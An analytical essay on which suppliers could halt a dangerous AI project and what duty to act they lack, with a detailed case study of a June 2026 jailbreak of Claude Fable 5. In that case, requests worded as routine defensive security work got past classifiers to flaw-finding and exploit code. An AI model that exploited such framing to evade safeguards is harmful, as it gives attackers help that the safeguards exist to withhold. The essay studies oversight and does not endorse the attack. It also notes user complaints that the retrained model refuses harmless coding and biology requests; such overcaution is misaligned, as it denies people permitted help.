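# Cloud providers, chipmakers and insurers: companies that could constrain a dangerous AI project but have no duty to

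## Who could stop an AI project, and what a duty to act would mean

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend heavily on compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of AI chips, and notes that developers often rent these facilities because building them costs so much upfront. Developers also need new chips to grow, and they look for insurance against claims that may arise from their products. Cloud providers, chipmakers and insurers therefore each supply something that a frontier project uses, and each could stop supplying it.

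Suppliers matter for safety because they could halt a dangerous project when the developer will not and no government does so in time. A means of constraint is anything a private firm can withhold, suspend or price to slow or stop an AI project. A mandate is a legal or contractual duty to receive warnings, assess them and decide how to respond. Many suppliers have a means of constraint but, as a rule, no mandate.

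### What each firm can withhold

| Firm | What it can withhold | How soon the effect comes | Effect on a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The compute on which the project runs | Minutes to months | Stops it if the developer has nowhere else to go; otherwise delays it |
| Chipmaker | Future chips, repairs and software support | Months to years | Slows its growth |
| Insurer | Cover against loss | The next policy renewal | Raises its cost |

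A cloud provider rents compute to others, whether it runs a large general cloud, as Amazon does, or leases out a single data centre. SpaceX entered the business in May 2026, when Anthropic took the whole capacity of its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, as IBTimes UK reported in *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). A provider can constrain a customer with a cutoff, which suspends or terminates the customer's access. A cutoff interrupts any training run on the provider's machines and takes offline any models the customer serves from them. Heim and colleagues rate cutoffs as "highly feasible" because providers control the hardware both physically and through their management software, and they say providers already use cutoffs widely.

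Cutting off a customer's computing power takes minutes technically, but contracts can stretch it to months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' written notice, but only after initial terms that expire in January and March 2027. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled unless a serious breach goes uncorrected. These clauses mainly determine what Anthropic must pay, and a provider may keep a separate right to suspend a customer that breaks its usage rules. But building a dangerous model doesn't necessarily break those rules, so a provider with evidence of one would still need to find a contract clause that lets it act.

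Whether a cutoff stops a project depends on where else the developer can get computing power. A small laboratory that rents one cluster from one provider would have to halt, but Anthropic probably would not. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it spreads its compute over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. The same analyst distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that already has power and permits. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic has told investors its remaining sites might not make up for the loss of a large one. Losing one big provider would therefore delay Anthropic, perhaps considerably, but only a joint withdrawal would halt its work. Even then, a developer that keeps a copy of its model's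 weights, the numbers that make up the model, can start again on other machines.

Developers that own their data centres are harder to constrain, because no cloud provider controls their access to chips. SpaceX told investors that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II site while also renting capacity to others (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic is moving partly in this direction. IBTimes UK describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which the company leases chips itself and has partners run the buildings that house them.

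A cutoff is also hard to target. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could not act against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They thought providers could probably tell large-scale training from the serving of finished models, using data on how the hardware is running. A provider able to do that might halt a training run while leaving the customer's public service up. Without such tools, a provider can only close or throttle the account, which also hurts everyone who relies on the developer. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by October 2025, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025).

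Chipmakers have less direct control. They include companies that design AI chips, such as Nvidia and AMD, and manufacturers, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). They can refuse future orders and withhold repairs and software updates, but chips already in a data centre keep running unless the chipmaker has built in a way to disable them remotely. The deal that Observer reported illustrates the delay before a refusal takes effect. In October 2025 Google and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would get up to a million of Google's chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity to come by 2026. Had Google refused, Anthropic would have kept the computing capacity it was already using but had less later. It would have looked for a substitute, and might have found one, since it also trains on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips.

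TSMC is much harder to replace. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability (an S-1 is the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares). Newsbeast adds that Anthropic said efforts to expand advanced production outside Taiwan were still at an early stage. A refusal by TSMC would therefore constrain an AI project. But TSMC sells to chip designers, which sell to many buyers, so it could hardly deny chips to one dangerous project without denying them to a large part of the industry.

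An insurer can refuse to cover a risk or charge more for covering it. It usually makes these changes at renewal, which for many commercial policies is once a year. Cover is affirmative when the policy names a risk and promises to pay for it. It is silent when the policy neither names the risk nor excludes it, so a claim may succeed even though nobody set a price for the risk. An exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from the cover. Insurers have a particular reason to exclude AI risks, which is correlated loss. Many policyholders could suffer losses at the same time from one cause, such as a fault in a model they all use, and the premiums of unaffected policyholders would then not be enough to pay the claims.

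Losing cover would not by itself stop a rich developer. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also described the market for AI cover as nascent and warned that it might not get some cover on reasonable terms, or at all, as IT Masters Mag reported in *IPO de Anthropic*. It sold its shares anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A company with that much money can pay ordinary claims itself. It could not pay for a catastrophe, but victims would bear much of that loss, and the prospect of it restrains the company less than an insurance premium would. Smaller developers are more exposed, because customers or lenders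 may refuse to deal with them if they are uninsured. If the law required developers to have insurance to operate, insurers could stop even the largest by refusing cover.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers, as Infobae notes from the prospectus, and Google also designs chips. These firms therefore have reasons to keep Anthropic in business and reasons to want it weakened. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors of a milder version of this problem, in which a cloud company favours its own models when it allocates compute. If one of these firms cut Anthropic off and cited safety, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether safety was the reason.

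### The five parts of a mandate

Strategic warning is the work intelligence services do to try to give governments early notice of attacks and crises. Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) is a classic text by an analyst who did this work for the US Department of Defense for thirty years. It treats as an axiom that an analyst's warning is useless unless it reaches the decision-maker and convinces him, and that it must also lead to action where vital interests are at stake. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) separately assesses a warning's accuracy and timeliness, how well it travelled through the organisation, and how receptive the decision-makers were, because a warning can do well on one count and badly on another. Both works are mainly about governments, where ministers and commanders are responsible for responding to warnings. They may decide to hold back, and Grabo grants that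 they can have compelling reasons, since mobilising an army is costly and can provoke the attack it is meant to deter. But deciding how to respond is still part of their job. If a testing laboratory sends a cloud provider's managers evidence that a customer's model is dangerous, the managers have no duty to do anything about it.

Evidence of that sort is a third-party finding: evidence of danger in an AI system that comes from someone other than its developer or the firm that has to act. Suppliers can raise alarms too, as Amazon did in June 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. In either case it takes a mandate to make a response somebody's job, and a working mandate has five parts:

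- a named recipient for warnings
- a duty to assess them
- a standard of evidence
- authority to act
- protection from liability for acting in good faith

The recipient of a warning must be an office or person that outsiders can find, or a researcher with an urgent result will end up writing to a sales contact. A duty to assess means that the recipient must read the warning. It also implies having staff or outside help able to judge technical claims about AI systems, which a company that leases out one data centre may lack. The standard of evidence sets how strong the case must be before the firm responds, from reasonable suspicion to near proof. Authority is the legal power to suspend a customer, refuse an order or exclude a loss without breaking a contract or a law. Protection from liability covers a firm that acts honestly on the evidence and turns out to be wrong. Without it, a developer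 that lost a training run to a false alarm would sue.

Any one of these parts can do harm without the others. A firm with a duty to act but no protection will tend to find every warning unconvincing. If firms have protection but no standard of evidence to meet, a cloud company could hobble a rival and claim to be acting out of caution. A firm with authority but no one assigned to receive warnings will act, if at all, on whatever its executives happen to hear.

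Banks in the United States have nearly all the elements of a duty to act. Under the federal rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), a bank must report certain transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they serve a crime or have no lawful purpose. The rule thus names a recipient and sets a standard of evidence, and the words "has reason to suspect" oblige the bank to examine the information it has. The law also shields the bank from lawsuits over the report. The rule gives the bank both the authority and the duty to disclose, but it does not cover freezing the money or closing the account, which depend on other law and the bank's contract with its customer. A similar mandate for a cloud provider might therefore require it to tell a public body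 what it knows and let that body decide whether to cut off service.

The comparison with banks is common in writing on AI and extends to know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a company to verify who its customers are and, in some versions, what they use the service for. Heim and colleagues make this comparison and point out that far fewer providers can host a frontier project than there are banks, which should make supervision easier. Cloud providers also already have a similar duty under laws that require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

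Suppliers have little beyond contractual authority to act against dangerous AI systems. Heim and colleagues observe that a provider can enforce its own terms of service and could write AI safety conditions into them. SpaceX will be able to end its agreements with Anthropic simply by giving notice once the initial terms have run. A chipmaker can turn down an order that it has not yet accepted, and an insurer can decline to renew. None of this comes with a designated recipient for warnings, a duty to assess them, an agreed standard of evidence or protection from lawsuits. Insurers are a partial exception on assessment, because they study a risk before they price it. But they do so in their own financial interest, and a danger to people who could never bring a claim under the policy need not affect the premium.

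The incentives then mostly favor inaction. According to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on cloud computing with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. A provider that cut Anthropic off because of a third-party finding would risk losing that income and being sued for damages. If it ignored the finding, it would keep the income and breach no duty to act.

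## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. Amazon had commercial reasons to stay quiet, because it was one of Anthropic's cloud providers, sold access to the model, and had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023, according to GeekWire. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, still took the finding to the US government. About a day later, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to shut the model down worldwide. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first time the US used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

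### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help an attacker. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began selling access to Fable 5 the same day through Bedrock, its service for using AI models. AWS (2026) told customers that the model had "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use".

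The government knew that the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. Anthropic claimed explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Administration officials replied that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order of 2 June, which called for a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. That scheme did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out.

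Amazon's researchers tested the new model within days and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get answers that a model's safeguards should block. Jassy spoke to officials about it on Thursday 11 June, but accounts differ on how the subject came up. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about something else, and officials told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He spoke to Bessent that day. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report.

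These accounts are compatible if Jassy raised the matter in passing, officials asked for more, and Amazon then sent its report. But the accounts of a chance remark and of a government request both come from people familiar with Amazon, which had reason not to appear to be accusing a company it had invested in. Amazon has confirmed neither account. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

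At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

By Friday morning, senior White House officials were involved. Cai and Haslett report that Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the matter, and that officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

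An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead links the 90-minute deadline to the written order that came in the early evening. The earlier time is better supported because Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the order, although they too rely on a source familiar with Anthropic.

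Amodei argued in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials that the bypass was specific and far less dangerous than one that would defeat all the safeguards. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. The two sides may be describing the same calls, in which Amodei disputed that there was anything serious to resolve.

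The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the rule took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company closed both models to everyone. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records a 9:26 p.m. notice in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The public had lost access to Fable 5 by about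 10 p.m.

Lutnick had intended a complete withdrawal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### How serious the finding was

People who read Amazon's report describe modest findings. When the researchers worded their requests as ordinary defensive work on software, Fable 5 pointed out security flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the report showed the model finding flaws in at least four programs. GeekWire quotes him as calling the results "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

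Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked what defenders ask every day and the model had done what its makers built it to do. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her, though she told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Dozens of other experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop. Their signatures are weaker evidence about the report itself. Moussouris wrote that the signatories were sure the controls were a mistake "whatever the paper says", so their case rested mainly on how much defenders need such models.

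Anthropic argued in its defence that the finding was narrow and that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of those flaws. Anthropic gave that task to eight models, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

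Anthropic also explained that its safeguards had blocked such harmless work because it sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably innocent. That way, someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got into the margin but not past it. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a more serious failure that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

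In its first public statement, on 12 June, Anthropic referred to "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit code, which it acknowledged in a later statement on 30 June. It may not have had all the evidence on 12 June, since it said the government had given it only a verbal account. Still, officials who had seen the exploit code and read the first statement could reasonably have thought Anthropic was playing the matter down.

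The administration based its view on the power of the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model can find the same four sets of flaws. If some wording gets past the safeguards of a much stronger model, someone with more time than Amazon's researchers might use it to get something no weaker model could supply.

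Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully resolve that worry, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not the most that anyone could obtain by the same method. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product. The administration produced no example of the technique yielding anything worse. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, but doesn't show how much more the same method could have produced.

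### Who assessed the report, and by what standard

Nobody had named an office to receive such warnings. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent was Amazon's point of contact although he does not directly oversee AI testing. He was a sensible person to call, because he had been leading the response to Mythos over the risk that AI-assisted hacking posed to the financial system. But Jassy reached him through White House officials with whom Jassy was already speaking. A small data-centre operator or an independent researcher with the same report would not have had those contacts.

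The government had technical staff who could judge the report. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Another official told Axios that the government did its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but didn't say whether that was before or after the order. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

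Any assessment before the order must have been quick. Jassy raised the finding on Thursday and, by Anthropic's account, the demand to withdraw came at 1 p.m. on Friday. That is enough time to confirm that a jailbreak works, but very little to find out how far it reaches or to compare the results with what older models produce. Anthropic's whole defence rested on that comparison.

Officials had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic criticized them for this, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses and that applying the same test across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The closest officials came to a standard was to say that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. That rule identifies which models deserve scrutiny, but not what a tester must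 find in one before the government may have it withdrawn.

Anthropic also had little chance to contest the decision before it took effect. The directive was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Kessler said that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no interagency review had taken place. Anthropic could sue, or apply for a licence from the same department that had just imposed the controls. It chose to comply and negotiate, while saying publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

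A court challenge to the directive would have had some legal grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The essay also questions whether using a model counts as an export at all. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is actually released. A Fable 5 user receives answers but never sees the model's weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department would probably reply that access amounts to gradual release, because a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. A company called Legion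 Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

Amazon's warning may also have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. Axios reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security concerns or hostility to the company had motivated the order. White House officials denied any link with the Pentagon dispute and described the controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem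 or pause access. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a similar report about another developer would have the same effect.

### The end of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the first safeguard changes Anthropic offered inadequate, and that the company then made further changes. The heads of several agencies then gave their approval one after another.

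Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. He dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version whose safeguards Amazon had tested, stayed under the full restriction. This makes sense if the government was worried about who had access, because it could vet the listed organisations but not the general public.

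On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is less clear why the model had to be taken down, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

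Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard

The new classifier affects ordinary users because it flags harmless coding requests more often. Some users also complained that the model now refused basic biology questions, according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The article discloses that a colleague sits on Amazon's board.

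Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score higher on effort and ease of discovery because the requests were ordinary. The overall score would depend on how the measures are weighted, and Anthropic has an interest in weighting the first one heavily because it used that measure to defend itself. Even so, a shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue over on 12 June.

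### What Amazon did with its own powers

Amazon appears to have told Anthropic before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" the company, and they place this before Jassy's call. They don't give the time or describe Anthropic's reply. Anthropic's timeline begins with the government learning of the report and includes no earlier notice from Amazon. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy called, so Anthropic had at most that long to respond before Amazon told the government. Security researchers commonly give a software maker weeks to fix a flaw before they publish it, though they may alert a government sooner if they think people are in danger.

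Amazon apparently kept selling Fable 5 through Bedrock for about a day after Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent. Axios, Fortune and Politico report no suspension by Amazon before the AWS notice on Friday evening, which attributed the withdrawal to Anthropic's request.

Amazon was selling Fable 5 itself, so it had the technical means to take it off sale without the usual difficulty of targeting a single model. AWS did so that Friday evening, when it removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and left Opus 4.8 running. Its contract with Anthropic may not have let it do this without being asked.

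Suspending Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock would also have achieved little, because attackers could still have used it through Anthropic's own platforms, Google Cloud or Microsoft. Cutting off Anthropic's computing power would have had a greater effect, but it would also have disrupted other Claude models. The government could end access on all these platforms with one letter, so if Amazon believed the danger was real, telling the government was more effective than anything it could do alone.

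That explains the call to Bessent better than it explains the continued sales. Jassy may not have thought Fable 5 especially dangerous. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other developers' models, which is a much broader concern than the one the government acted on. Amazon may also have been waiting for a fix, or may not have wanted to lose customers to Google and Microsoft over a symbolic gesture. The known facts fit each of these explanations.

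Once the government had the report, Amazon had little say over what followed. It isn't clear that Jassy expected export controls, and Amazon stepped back from the negotiations. Its security testers did help Anthropic improve the safeguards, as AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. By then Amazon had been unable to sell the model for almost three weeks, and some of its employees were joking that the company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI developers less open with the government. It could also make their suppliers less open, because they now know that a report of one narrow bypass can lead to a product they sell being withdrawn worldwide.

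## SpaceX's claimed right to take back compute from Anthropic

Amazon took its concern about Claude Fable 5 to the government and kept supplying Anthropic with compute. A month earlier, Elon Musk had claimed that SpaceX, the rocket company he runs, had the right to take back compute it supplied to Anthropic. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Musk then wrote on X, his social network, that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", but reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduces the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

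A contract that let a supplier take back compute on safety grounds would give it explicit authority to stop a frontier developer's work. It isn't publicly known whether SpaceX has such a contract with Anthropic.

### What Musk claimed

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the condition was not in the press release and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. SpaceX described the agreements to investors on 1 June in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That description covers the price, the chips, the exit terms and Anthropic's ownership of its models, but includes no condition about harm. Press accounts from October and November of Anthropic's prospectus don't mention one either.

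A summary can leave out a clause, so this isn't conclusive. But Anthropic would have had good reason to warn investors if a competitor's chief executive could withdraw its compute on his own judgement. Musk may just have been describing, in grander language, an ordinary right to end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

Taken literally, his condition would also apply late, because it requires that an AI "engages in actions" that do harm. If a testing laboratory showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, that evidence would be among the most useful for preventing a disaster, but Anthropic could argue that the condition had not been met because nobody had yet been harmed.

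Musk also did not say who would decide. Hajdari notes in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* that Musk gave no threshold for harm, so the judgement could be his alone. Willison assumed the same and called the arrangement a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX's corporate structure offers little check on Musk. He is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and SpaceX told investors that he would be able to elect a majority of the board.

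Musk's assessment of Anthropic before the deal was informal. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to understand how they made Claude good for humanity, and that he was impressed. Roytburg quotes him as saying, "Nobody set off my evil detector". Three months earlier, according to IBTimes UK, he had accused Claude of hating white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". Anthropic may have persuaded him in those meetings, but he published no criteria that others could use to check either judgment.

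### How either side can leave

The companies have disclosed exit terms that don't depend on harm at all. These terms changed as the deal grew.

| Disclosure | What Anthropic pays | When either side may leave |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, less at first | On 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's amendment, 1 June 2026 | The same | On 90 days' notice after an initial three months |
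| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October 2026, and its amendment of 10 November | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029; about $3.1 billion a month once all capacity arrives, expected in December 2026 | On 90 days' written notice after lock-ins that end in January and March 2027 |

Investors first read the deal as a three-year commitment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) valued it at nearly $45 billion over three years, but noted the 90-day exit. Musk then wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, and called the deal "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center*. The Information reported that SpaceX afterwards updated its prospectus to describe an initial three months followed by 90 days' notice, or about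 180 days in total. Musk's phrasing suggests about 270 days, so he was probably counting the notice period twice.

By October the two companies had agreed to further deals and amendments, which pushed back the earliest date for giving notice. Infobae estimates that if SpaceX gave notice as soon as each lock-in ended, the agreements would end in late April and late June 2027. Anthropic would therefore pay the full $120.5 billion only if neither company left early.

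SpaceX's deal with Google has a similar exit, so SpaceX did not design this one for Anthropic in particular. In June it agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google for $920 million a month, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to the filing quoted by the newsletter robonomics in *SpaceX*. The exit is probably meant to provide commercial flexibility. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and that, if compute became very tight, "we might need it back at some point". He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out. SpaceX similarly told investors that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needed to.

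### Why the exit is both too broad and too slow

A no-fault exit lets a company end a contract without giving a reason. If SpaceX saw convincing evidence that Anthropic was building something dangerous, it could give notice without proving the danger to a court. That would help a careful supplier, since evidence of danger in an AI system may be secret or disputed. But SpaceX could also give notice because it wanted the chips for Grok, its own AI model, or because Musk had changed his mind about Anthropic. No one would have to receive a warning, assess it or meet a standard of evidence before SpaceX gave notice.

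Once the lock-ins end, SpaceX could also influence Anthropic without using the exit, by threatening to leave unless Anthropic delayed a model, accepted outside testing or paid more. The disclosed terms don't distinguish safety demands from commercial ones. Gene Munster, a managing partner at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg in May that he gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He said the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision", and attributed his doubt to Musk's history of changing his mind.

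Anthropic can leave on the same terms, which weakens such a threat. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. It suggested that the SpaceX contract would not run beyond mid-2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company is known to have given notice.

Ninety days is a long time in an emergency. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June and withdrew them 18 days later. A supplier that had given 90 days' notice on the day of the order would have got its machines back on 10 September. In the meantime, Anthropic could have finished a training run, served its models to customers and moved its work elsewhere. It keeps ownership of its models and data under the SpaceX agreements, so it could take the weights with it. Andrew Moore,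 a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. A 90-day notice would give it time to carry out the three-month plan.

The lock-ins extend the delay further. If someone found a serious danger in December 2026, SpaceX could not use the no-fault exit to take back any of the capacity until late April 2027.

SpaceX runs the buildings, so it could switch the machines off at once and accept a lawsuit. It would then have to show that the contract or the law excused the shutdown, and a court would examine the evidence only afterward. A harm clause of the kind Musk described would matter most in this situation. If the contract has one that allows immediate action, SpaceX could act within a day with some legal cover. Without such a clause, it would have to choose between waiting for months and risking a breach of contract.

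### Terms at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's contracts with its three large cloud providers mostly lack this easy exit. A provider can generally end its contract only if Anthropic commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. This is a poor test of danger, because some breaches endanger nobody and a developer can build a dangerous model without breaking its contract. Anthropic must also pay for capacity it doesn't use, according to a Data Center Dynamics report relayed by Infobae. The Amazon commitment runs from May 2026 to April 2036, according to the prospectus, as cited in Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars*.

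Providers can usually also suspend a customer without ending the contract. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure publish standard terms for ordinary customers. Under the 2025 AWS Customer Agreement, Amazon could suspend an account immediately on notice if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk to its services or to any third party. It could also do so if the use might be unlawful or expose someone to liability, or if the customer had broken the agreement. The agreement included an acceptable use policy that barred customers from attacking other people's computers and from promoting violence or other serious harm.

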